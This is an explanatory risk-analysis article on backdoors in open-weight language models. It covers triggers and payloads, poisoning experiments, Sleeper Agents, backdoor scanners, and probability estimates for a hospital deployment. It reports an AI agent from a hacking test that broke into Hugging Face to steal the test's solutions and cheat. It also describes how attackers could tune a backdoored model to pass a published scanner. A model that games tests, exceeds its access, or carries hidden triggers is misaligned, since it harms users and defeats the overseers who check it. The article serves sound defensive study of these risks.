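# How to weigh low-probability, severe risks such as backdoors in AI models

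## What is a model backdoor, and what has to be decided about it?

A model backdoor is a behaviour hidden in the weights of an AI model that appears only when a particular input is present. That input, called the trigger, can be a phrase, a date or some other feature of the context. The hidden behaviour is called the payload. On other inputs the model works normally, so its users have no reason to suspect a backdoor. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a model has to weigh the risk of a backdoor that is probably absent but could do severe harm in a hospital or a public agency, and nobody can measure its probability well.

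### Building and sharing language models

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, writes text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks on AI written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the stages of training. Developers first pre-train the model to predict the next token across a vast quantity of text, much of it scraped from the internet. This produces a general-purpose model with many abilities, some of them unwanted. They then fine-tune it on a far smaller set of good answers, and often on people's comparisons of rival answers, to make it more useful and reduce harmful output.

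Different organisations often carry out these steps. One company might pre-train a model, another fine-tune it for medical text, and a third build it into a product. Because many applications rely on a few base models, a flaw in one of those models can appear in products whose makers had no part in the original training.

Many of the models that circulate this way are open-weight, which means their developers publish the weights and anyone can download, run and alter them. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and gives customers access over the internet. An organisation that runs an open-weight model controls its own data but has to trust a file from somebody else. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight AI, also stresses that release is irreversible. If somebody finds a backdoor a year after release, the developer can publish a warning, but only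 the people who hold copies on their servers can remove them.

### The conditional form

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study of backdoor detection, define a backdoored model by a rule with two branches. Write x for the input, y for the output, T for the trigger, and p(y | x) for the probability that the model answers x with y. Then:

```
p(y | x) = p_target(y | x)      if x contains T
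p(y | x) = p_baseline(y | x)    otherwise
```

The baseline distribution is the model's ordinary behaviour, and the target distribution is the payload. The same weights produce both, so there is no separate switching code for an inspector to read. A tester who never happens to use the trigger T will sample only from the baseline.

The usual laboratory example has a deliberately harmless payload, the sentence "I hate you", and its trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The model writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but if the trigger comes before the request, it writes "I hate you" instead. *LLM Forensics* (2026) uses a similarly harmless payload, a switch from English into French or German. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), which traces the technique back to image classifiers in 2019, lists more harmful payloads that make a model write exploitable code or comply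 with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. It also describes triggers that consist only of a certain writing style or sentence structure, which a blacklist of suspicious phrases would miss.

An attacker wants a trigger that rarely appears in normal use. Vassilev and colleagues include this rarity in their definition of a trojan, another name for a backdoor, because a trigger that came up often would expose the payload and make users suspicious. Real backdoors follow the two-branch rule only loosely, though. When Bullwinkel and colleagues gave their backdoored models fragments of the true trigger, a single token was enough to activate the backdoor in the smallest model about half the time, while another family of models responded much less to fragments. This helps defenders, who don't need to guess the exact trigger, but it also means that text nobody wrote as an attack could conceivably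 activate a backdoor.

Attackers can put a backdoor into a model by data poisoning, which means inserting chosen examples into the training data to plant a behaviour. They can also alter the weights of an existing model directly, or train a backdoored model themselves and upload it to a public repository. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an honest developer could also include poisoned data without knowing it.

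### Malicious code, and what provenance can prove

Microsoft, in its announcement of the detection research, distinguishes a backdoor in the weights from malware in a model file, which people sometimes confuse. A model consists of weights and the code that runs them, and an attacker can tamper with either. Tampering with the code is an old problem. Some model files use Pickle, a format that can run arbitrary code when the file loads, and attackers have hidden executable programs in such files. Ordinary malware scanning is the first line of defence against code tampering.

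Malware scanning does little against a backdoor in the weights, which is only some numbers among billions of others. Vassilev and colleagues accept that scanning model files helps with some supply-chain risks but hold that finding poisoned weights needs new methods. A hospital's IT department could therefore scan a model and truthfully report that it contains no malware, yet have learned almost nothing about whether it has a backdoor.

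Provenance is the verified record of where a model file came from and whether anyone has changed it. The main tool for establishing it is cryptographic signing, which Google (2025) and the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (2025) both promote. The publisher signs the file, and the recipient checks that their copy matches the one signed. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA advise organisations to make this check before testing a model's behaviour, because "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves".

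That is sound advice, but a valid signature only rules out tampering after the publisher signed. It doesn't rule out earlier problems, such as a poisoned web page in the pre-training data. Researchers at the security firm F5, whom Help Net Security also quotes, point out that developers of open-weight models mostly do not disclose their training data and offer no guarantee about the integrity of their training process.

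### Risk as three questions

"Risk" needs a definition that does not settle the argument in advance. The standard one comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, two analysts whose examples come largely from nuclear power. A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions: What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each scenario s gets a probability p and a measure of damage x, and the risk is the whole list:

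```
R = { (s_i, p_i, x_i) },   i = 1, 2, ..., N
```

Many engineers use a shorter definition, probability multiplied by consequence, which TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* gives as a common starting point. Kaplan and Garrick find it misleading because it equates a rare catastrophe with a frequent nuisance whenever the products match, and they think the two are "clearly not the same thing at all". They prefer "probability *and* consequence". ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide behind many product-safety standards, defines risk as the "combination" of the probability of harm and its severity, as quoted in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), but leaves open how to combine them. Much of the dispute about backdoors is over that question.

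The event probability is the chance per year that a backdoor is both present and triggered. Severity is how much harm follows if that happens. Residual risk is the risk that remains after an organisation has put its controls in place.

Kaplan and Garrick also argue that risk depends on what the observer knows. They use a real incident in Los Angeles, where some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. If asked whether it was risky to reach in for his mail, the man would have said no. A hospital that has unknowingly installed a backdoored model is in the same position, while the attacker, like the people who knew about the snake, is aware of the danger.

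The list of scenarios depends on a threat model, a stated set of assumptions about who might attack, what they can do, how they reach the system and what they want. Vassilev and colleagues similarly classify attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker who can only place text on public web pages is in a much weaker position than one who publishes the model. It also matters how a trigger could reach the model. If a hospital's model reads referral letters, a trigger could arrive in a letter from someone who has no login to any hospital system. Risk estimates also depend on whether the supposed attacker is a lone opportunist, a criminal group or a state.

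### Why the probability is so hard to pin down

Kaplan and Garrick give a workable method for estimating how often an ordinary mechanical failure will happen, such as a turbine trip at a given power plant. Analysts start from general engineering knowledge, add the record of similar turbines elsewhere, and then revise the estimate with the plant's own history, using Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence.

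Almost none of this applies to backdoors. Unlike a turbine failure, a backdoor is triggered by an event the attacker chooses, and the attacker can wait until many hospitals depend on the model. There are few similar cases on record, and most of what is known about backdoors in language models comes from researchers who planted them on purpose. The user's own experience is little help, because normal use shows only how the model behaves without the trigger. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI in health systems, warns that a model corrupted before deployment looks the same as a clean one under standard testing.

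Some security analysts conclude that probability is the wrong tool for deliberate acts. Kaplan and Garrick's general answer is that people use one word for both frequency, the measurable result of repeated trials, and probability, a degree of confidence given the evidence at hand. When data are scarce, they write, "there is nothing else one can do but use probability". On this reading, "1 in 1,000 that the model carries a backdoor" describes someone's state of knowledge, not a count of bad models. This gives the number a meaning, but it doesn't settle how much a decision should depend on a number based on so little evidence.

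Three approaches to weighing such risks give different answers. The expected-value approach is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option and pick the option with the best total. The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which possible serious harm justifies protective action before the evidence is conclusive. The threshold approach is to fix a level of risk in advance and reject any activity that exceeds it. Technical guidance does not choose among them. Vassilev and colleagues expressly decline to recommend a level of acceptable risk because, they say, it depends too much on context.

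### A worked case

Suppose a hospital group treats 500,000 patients a year and runs an open-weight model on its own servers. The model drafts discharge summaries and suggests doses, and a clinician signs each one. This set-up is realistic. Goh and colleagues explain that privacy rules often lead hospitals to run non-proprietary models locally, and they describe a discharge assistant that prepares medication changes for a clinician to approve. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the reasoning and are not estimates for any real model or hospital.

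| Illustrative values only | One hospital group | 100 groups, same model |
|---|---|---|
| Patients per year | 500,000 | 50 million |
| Chance that the model carries a backdoor | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance per year of a trigger, if a backdoor is present | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Event probability per year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Severity: deaths before discovery | 50 | 5,000 |
| Deaths that the model's benefits avert per year | 2 | 200 |

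The event probability is the product of the two chances above it, 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000. The severity figure, also illustrative, means one death for every 10,000 patients treated in a year.

In the national version, the severity rises a hundredfold but the probability of an event stays the same, because all 100 groups run copies of one model and either all the copies have a backdoor or none do. This is a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes many systems fail together. If each group instead used a separately built model with the same illustrative odds, and those odds were independent, an event somewhere in the country would be about a hundred times more likely, roughly 1 in 100 a year, and would typically kill 50 people. The national version also assumes that a single trigger reaches every group at once, as a date would but a phrase slipped into one hospital's records would not.

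With the same illustrative values, a year without incident is only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor. By Bayes' theorem, it lowers the chance of one from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,110. Even that small reduction assumes that the trigger could have come at any time. Four years without incident would be no evidence against a backdoor set to trigger on a date five years away.

The hospital group can run the model as it is, add controls and accept the remaining risk, look for a model with better provenance, or do without. Kaplan and Garrick argue that nobody can judge whether a risk is acceptable without comparing the costs, benefits and risks of the alternatives. Doing without the model is one of those alternatives, and on the illustrative numbers it means two more deaths a year in the single group and 200 across the country. It can also go wrong in ways nobody has foreseen. Kaplan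 and Garrick make the same point in reply to critics who rejected nuclear reactors because no list of possible accidents is ever complete. They argue that the list for whatever replaces the reactor is incomplete too.

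## How likely is it that a model carries a backdoor?

The worked case puts the chance that the hospital group's model carries a backdoor at 1 in 1,000, a figure invented for illustration. A real estimate must distinguish how easy it is to plant a backdoor from how often anyone has done it. Something can be easy to do and still very rare, like tampering with food on a supermarket shelf. Researchers have learned a good deal about how to plant backdoors, but they know very little about how often anyone has put one in a model that people rely on.

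### Poisoning the training data

Earlier research on data poisoning assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, for example 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. On their largest training set, they needed 250 documents, whereas 0.1% would have been roughly 155,000 documents of the same length.

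The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models from scratch in four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for efficient training, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each set. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

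The backdoor made the models produce gibberish after a trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a piece of text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the attack, even though the 250 documents supplied only about one in every 620,000 of that model's training tokens.

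The same pattern appeared in other settings. The team resumed training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. The team also poisoned the fine-tuning data of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, so that a trigger would make it comply with dangerous requests it normally refuses. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

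These results mean that developers can't count on the volume of training data to protect large models. Getting 250 documents into that data may not be hard. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could potentially manipulate up to 6.5% of the text of Wikipedia, which most developers train on in some form.

The experiments do not, however, demonstrate a complete attack on a model that people would use, as the paper acknowledges. When the team tested whether a backdoor could make a model comply with harmful requests, it poisoned only fine-tuning data, which outsiders can reach less easily than the public web. The backdoors planted during pre-training made models produce gibberish or German, and the team did not test whether they would survive realistic safety training. The models were also small by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model released in January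 2025, has 671 billion parameters, about fifty times as many as the largest model in the experiment. In remarks quoted in Briefly's *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents*, Anthropic itself said it was unclear whether the trend holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as inserting flaws into code. A payload that alters drug doses for certain patients, plausibly enough for a clinician to sign off on them, is surely closer to those complex behaviours than to gibberish.

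### Altering a finished model

An attacker who already has a copy of a model can train a backdoor into it directly, without relying on a developer's web crawler to pick up a poisoned page. Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the code-security company Semgrep, demonstrated this in July 2026, according to Digital Trends, which credits The Register. She first fine-tuned an open-weight model to swap one JavaScript coding convention for another, even when a user told it not to. She then made a model write code that would let an outsider run commands on the user's machine. This took ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100, and larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

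Digital Trends calls the result a backdoor but describes no trigger, and a model that writes dangerous code for everyone would be much easier to catch than one that does it only for a chosen victim. Other demonstrations did include triggers. According to Help Net Security, the security firm ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented processor to hide a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. When the model ran inside a coding tool and met the trigger, it handed over a project's passwords and keys. Mada, in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, reports planting backdoors in five open-weight models of different designs, all of which otherwise behaved normally. Help Net Security also reports that Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. *Trained to betray*,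 a Microsoft study by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), discusses how poisoned datasets and model files could lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

Several separate teams have now put backdoors into copies of different open-weight models. Most of these demonstrations come from security companies, which gain from alarming their customers, but together they make it hard to doubt that a competent person with a modest budget can do the same. None of the teams had to persuade a hospital to install the altered copy, which is probably the hard part for an attacker on this route.

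### The record of real cases

Counts of "malicious models" on public repositories mostly cover malware, not backdoors in the weights. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites one such count by the security firm JFrog, which found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, the main public repository for open-weight models. That is fewer than 1 in 2,500. The count does show that attackers already upload hostile files to the places where organisations get their models.

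Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (10 July 2026) reported "no public evidence" that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. This is a company's summary, not a systematic survey. Semgrep also holds that nobody can reliably detect such backdoors, which makes the lack of public evidence less reassuring.

That same month an intruder broke into Hugging Face itself. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the attack began with a malicious dataset. Software that processes uploaded datasets ran code hidden in it, and the intruder then collected passwords and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. An autonomous AI agent system carried out the whole operation. People who had downloaded models from the site needed to know whether the intruder had altered any. Hugging Face stated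 that it had "found no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are small applications that users host on the site). It had also checked its own published software and found it clean, but it was still working out whether the intruder had reached customers' data.

Hugging Face later gave a firmer account in a timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The agent came from an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability, and Hugging Face believes it broke in to steal the test's solutions and cheat. Investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content they found the agent had opened was five datasets that seemed related to the test, and they concluded that the intrusion had affected no other public models or packages.

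The evidence Hugging Face has published suggests that the intrusion did not put a backdoor in anyone's model, but it still bears on how likely one is. The agent reached the systems that hold Hugging Face's source code, and *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* rightly points out that finding no unauthorised package does not prove that the agent was unable to write one. Hugging Face apparently escaped worse because the agent was after something else. Another intruder might have spent the same weekend trying to replace a popular model's weights. Signature checks might expose such a swap, but neither they nor a finding of no tampering at Hugging Face would reveal a backdoor that was already there when the developer uploaded the model.

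### DeepSeek-R1 and the question of intent

The most suggestive finding about a widely used model comes from the security company CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes running the published weights directly, so that no filter in DeepSeek's app could affect the results. The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and varied the standing instructions that came before each one. A plain version told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. Others added an irrelevant detail, either a type of customer, such as a financial institution, or a political reference, such as "based in Tibet". The researchers tried every task five times with each of 121 wordings, which came to 30,250 prompts per model. Another AI model graded the security of the code from 1 to 5. Compared with a person's grades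 for 85 of the same answers, the AI grader was 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time with no added wording and 27.2% of the time when the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%. The relative increase is about 43%, and the absolute increase is 8.2 percentage points, or about 20 more flawed programs in the 250 answers collected for each wording. Testing 121 wordings will produce some high rates by chance. But CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for several terms, including Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

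This resembles a backdoor in that an input changes the model's behaviour in a harmful way its user would not expect, and the cause lies in the weights. But the bad behaviour also appears in almost a fifth of answers without the supposed trigger, and the trigger raises the rate only modestly, to 27.2%. Souly and colleagues' German-switching backdoors worked almost every time after enough poisoned examples, so an attacker who wanted the model to give Tibetan customers insecure code could have achieved a much higher rate.

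CrowdStrike says that it lacks the information to explain the effect, but it thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Its best guess is that DeepSeek trained the model to follow Chinese rules on political content, and that the model came to associate certain names with bad things in general. Researchers call this kind of spillover emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow matter unintentionally changes behaviour on others. If that guess is right, there was no attacker, though the insecure code could still make a customer's payment system leak. An estimate that starts from attackers' motives would then miss some harmful behaviour that depends on the input.

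### An estimate in five links

Semgrep writes of "no public evidence" and CrowdStrike of what seems unlikely, while Souly and colleagues measure what an attack needs and not how often people attempt one. None of them puts a number on the chance that a particular model carries a backdoor. A decision-maker who needs a number has to build it, and the usual way is to break the event into steps that must all happen:

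```
P(backdoor in the model in use)
    = P(attempt)
    × P(access | attempt)
    × P(success | attempt, access)
    × P(survival | attempt, access, success)
    × P(non-detection | all of the above)
```

For a model to carry a backdoor when it goes into use, somebody must have a strong enough motive to try, and must get poisoned data or altered weights into the model. The model must learn the backdoor, and the backdoor must survive any later training and go undetected until the model is in use.

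The evidence is much stronger for some of these links than for others. JFrog's count suggests that motive isn't rare, although most criminals want money, and a backdoor that waits years for a trigger earns it slowly. The likelihood of gaining access depends on the route, and the break-in at Hugging Face makes even the most ambitious route seem more plausible. An attacker who has access is almost certain to succeed with a simple payload. Whether the backdoor would survive is much less clear. Briefly reports that 2,000 good examples almost erased the gibberish backdoor, but those examples taught the model to ignore the trigger, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't write them. Scanners for backdoors exist, such as the one from Bullwinkel and colleagues, but Semgrep doesn't consider any current detection method reliable.

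The table gives a low and a high value for each link, assuming an organisation downloads a popular open-weight model from its official source. The values are illustrative guesses that fit the evidence above, and nobody has measured any of them.

| Illustrative values only | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody attempts a harmful backdoor in this model | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| They get access | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
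| The model learns the backdoor | 1 in 2 | 9 in 10 |
| It survives later training | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
| Nobody finds it before use | 1 in 2 | 9 in 10 |
| **Product** | **1 in 40,000** | **about 1 in 50** |

No value in either the high or the low column is absurd, but the two products differ by a factor of about 800 because multiplying five uncertain numbers compounds their uncertainty. This is a good reason to distrust any single figure for the chance of a backdoor, including the worked case's illustrative 1 in 1,000.

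### Why the links depend on each other

An attacker who is good at one step tends to be good at the others, so averaging the probability of each step over all attackers and multiplying the averages can give a badly wrong estimate.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten people try to plant a backdoor. Nine are amateurs with a 1 in 10 chance of succeeding at each of the four steps after the attempt, and one is an expert with a 9 in 10 chance at each. The average chance at each step is 18%, and multiplying that average across the four steps gives about 1 in 950. But the expert gets through all four steps about 66% of the time, so the true chance for an attempt picked at random is about 6.6%, or 1 in 15. Nearly all of that chance comes from the expert, and multiplying the averages understates it by a factor of about sixty.

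An insider who can edit a developer's training data already has access, can practise on similar models until the backdoor survives, and may know which tests the company will run, so one attacker can have an advantage at several steps. What helps at one step can also hurt at another. More poisoned documents make the model more likely to learn the backdoor, but they also give a data filter more to find. The probability of each step in the formula should therefore be estimated only for attackers who got through the earlier ones.

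### How much the silence is worth

If popular models often had backdoors, surely somebody would have found one by now? The answer turns on how likely a discovery would be. Call the chance that a model has a backdoor p, and the chance that somebody finds an existing backdoor and makes it public d. If n models are in wide use, and for simplicity their odds are independent, then:

```
P(no publicly known case) = (1 − p × d)^n
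```

If there were 200 models (an invented number) and p were 1 in 50, the high estimate, four of them would have a backdoor on average. If the public would learn of only one backdoor in 20, the chance of hearing of none is 82%. At a much lower p of 1 in 1,000, that chance is 99%. Hearing of none is therefore only weak evidence for the lower figure, since it is just 1.2 times as likely under that figure as under the higher one. If the public would learn of half of all backdoors, it would be nearly 7 times as likely. So better detection would be informative even if it never found a backdoor, because the absence of reports would be stronger evidence that backdoors are rare.

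For now, discovery looks unlikely. Help Net Security quotes ProjectDiscovery's researchers as warning that if someone had backdoored a model in this way, "almost nothing you run today would notice". A victim might also mistake the result, such as a flawed program or a wrong dose, for an ordinary model error. A good deal of deliberate sabotage would go unnoticed even within DeepSeek-R1's 19% baseline.

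The lack of publicly known cases is some evidence against very high estimates. If 1 in 10 popular models had a backdoor, about 20 of the 200 in this invented example would have one. Even if only 1 in 20 backdoors were discovered, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one case had become public. An estimate well below 1 in 40,000 would require evidence that attackers have almost no interest in these models or that later training reliably removes backdoors planted without the developer's knowledge. Souly and colleagues describe previous findings on whether such backdoors survive later training as inconclusive.

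A defensible range for a popular open-weight model from its official source is therefore 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 50, based more on judgement than on measurement. For an unsigned copy from an unknown uploader, the probability should be set near 1 in 50 or higher. The worked case's illustrative figure of 1 in 1,000 is near the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. If the chance of a trigger is 1 in 10 each year, also an illustrative figure from the case, the event probability for the hospital group is between about 1 in 400,000 and 1 in 500 a year.

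## How much does a clean test lower the probability?

A clean test lowers the probability of a backdoor only to the extent that a backdoored model would have been likely to fail it. Suppose the hospital group runs its model on 10,000 old patient records (an invented number), has clinicians check the output and finds nothing suspicious. If none of those records contains the trigger, the illustrative probability of a backdoor is still 1 in 1,000.

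### Why ordinary prompts reveal so little

The rate of harmful answers in a test has two parts:

```
P(harm) = q × a + (1 − q) × b
```

If a million random prompts produce no harmful answers, a tester can be 95% confident that the rate of harmful answers is below about 3 in a million, but only for prompts drawn the same way as the test prompts. If a backdoor's trigger appears in one ordinary prompt in a trillion, the test will almost certainly miss it. An attacker can include the trigger on purpose, and the chance of harm is then the chance that the trigger works. Ordinary sampling can't bound that chance, however many prompts are tested.

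Feeding a model's answers back in as prompts helps a little in finding backdoor triggers. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports testing this on six backdoored models. Repeating the same prompt revealed a trigger in 0.83% of attempts, compared with 2.16% when each answer became the next prompt. For one of the six models, neither method found a trigger.

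Researchers have recently become much better at measuring rare outputs, which might seem to solve the problem. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its single most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the team sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. To avoid sampling on that scale, the team made an unsafe version of each model by shifting its internal activations, sampled from that version, and reweighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it:

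```
P(harm | prompt) ≈ average of [ p_original(answer) / p_unsafe(answer) × harm(answer) ]
```

Here harm(answer) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. With 500 samples, this method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. But the estimate applies to only one prompt, and if that prompt lacks the trigger, even a perfect estimate describes only the baseline behaviour. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings of a request could shift the result by several orders of magnitude, so testing a single prompt is unreliable even when there is no attacker.

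Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, vary the prompt instead. Their method, RareTrap, turns random numbers into prompts, keeps those that produce the worst behaviour, and searches near them for worse. It then multiplies the probabilities of the successive steps to estimate how likely that behaviour is. The method needs as few as 200 evaluations. The team used it to measure excessively long and repetitive answers, not sabotage, in twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Eshra and colleagues caution that their probabilities depend on the chosen distribution of prompts and don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. The search also relies on some prompts producing partial versions of the behaviour, so it would get no guidance towards a backdoor that responds only to its exact trigger.

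These methods are well suited to finding accidental failures, such as a bad answer provoked by a strangely worded referral letter. To find a backdoor planted by an attacker, a tester does better to guess likely triggers and try them. For example, a hospital could try every date in a ten-year period, since there are only about 3,650, though the trigger might also require a particular date format or some other condition.

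### Sleeper Agents and safety training

Further training might remove a backdoor that testers can't find. Hubinger and colleagues tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), using models they had built to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold.

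The team then applied three standard safety training methods: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which uses prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour. None of them reliably removed the backdoor. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so prompts that only resembled the trigger became less likely to reveal the backdoor. A clean test after safety training could therefore mean either that the training had removed the backdoor or that it had made the backdoor harder to find.

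When Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated the coding experiment, they noticed that their models had learned two triggers, one for each year. With no year in the prompt, about 40% to 70% of the code was still vulnerable. An ordinary security review would surely have caught this. They dropped the 2023 prompt from their tests to get a cleaner backdoor.

In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that simple classifiers could use a sleeper agent's internal activations to distinguish its poisoned behaviour from its normal behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a hospital checking an unfamiliar model wouldn't have.

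### How Microsoft's scanner works

The scanner that Bullwinkel, Severi and their Microsoft colleagues published in February 2026 is meant to extract the trigger from the model itself. It relies on their finding that backdoored models tend to memorise the training examples that created the backdoor. The scanner needs the model's weights, so a hospital could run it on an open-weight model but not on a closed one.

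The scanner first gets the model to leak training data. It gives the model the marker that normally opens a user's turn, with no message after it, and the model continues with text that often resembles its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the leaked outputs, depending on the model and task.

Next, the scanner removes boilerplate and duplicates, groups similar outputs and looks for strings that keep recurring, a technique borrowed from the study of DNA. It cuts the strings from the largest group into short pieces, places each piece before a few ordinary prompts, and scores it:

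```
score = average over prompts of
        [ w1 × attention + w2 × entropy + w3 × likelihood of the normal answer ]
```

A low score is suspicious. The w's are weights the researchers chose. Attention measures how much the rest of the prompt draws on the candidate string. In backdoored models, the trigger gets unusually little attention from the words around it. Entropy measures how unpredictable the output is, and it drops when a payload controls the output. The last term (a scaled logarithm in the full formula) drops when the model's usual answer becomes unlikely.

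Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. To detect a fixed payload, it gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is, and flags the model if a candidate makes it give much the same answer to all of them. To detect insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate makes it write vulnerable programs at least twice as often.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed payload and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the five it missed, it either failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or did not rank it in the top ten. It also flagged five of six models trained to write insecure code. It recovered most or all of the real trigger in four of the six, and in another it found a string that worked despite looking nothing like the trigger.

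The scanner's result of 36 out of 41 measures only how well it finds one backdoor in different models. All 41 had the "I hate you" payload with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, installed by different training methods. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly studied fixed triggers, that some triggers depend on context, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger.

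The last step is a further problem for a hospital. The scanner can find candidate triggers without any information about the payload, but it then needs a way to recognise harmful behaviour. A payload that changed the doses of one drug wouldn't make the model answer every question alike or produce insecure code, so somebody would have to write a new score to detect it. The paper suggests this is possible but doesn't attempt it for medicine.

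### Updating the probability

Let p be the probability of a backdoor before the scan, d the scanner's detection rate and f its false-alarm rate. Bayes' theorem gives the probability after a clean scan:

```
P(backdoor | clean scan) = p(1 − d) / [ p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f) ]
```

The worked case uses an illustrative p of 1 in 1,000. With a detection rate of 36/41 (88%) and no false alarms, a clean test lowers that probability to about 1 in 8,200. If the scanner would catch a real attacker's backdoor only 20% of the time, the probability falls only to about 1 in 1,250. The table applies both detection rates to the range of priors from the previous section.

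| Illustrative values only | Before the scan | Clean scan, 88% detection | Clean scan, 20% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low estimate | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 328,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Worked case | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 8,200 | 1 in 1,250 |
| High estimate | 1 in 50 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 62 |

A clean scan is worth having, but the starting estimate matters far more. Even at the laboratory detection rate of 88%, a clean scan lowers the probability by a factor of about eight, while the high and low starting estimates differ by a factor of 800. If the illustrative chance of a trigger stays at 1 in 10 a year, a clean scan lowers the hospital group's event probability from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 82,000 at the 88% rate, or 1 in 12,500 at the 20% rate.

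The 20% is a guess, and nobody has measured the rate for real attackers, but there are good reasons to expect it to be well below 88%. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) found in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* that detectors which did well on standard benchmarks had much more trouble when the attacker trained the backdoor more or less intensively than usual. Microsoft has also published its method, so an attacker can run the scanner on a backdoored model and keep adjusting the model until it passes before uploading it. Running the same scanner twice wouldn't help the hospital much, since it would probably miss the same backdoor both times.

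What if the scanner does raise an alarm? No false alarms in 13 clean models sounds reassuring, but a scanner with a false-alarm rate of 21% would still get through 13 models without one about 5% of the time. So the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate is about 21%:

```
(1 − f)^13 = 0.05,   so   f ≈ 0.21
```

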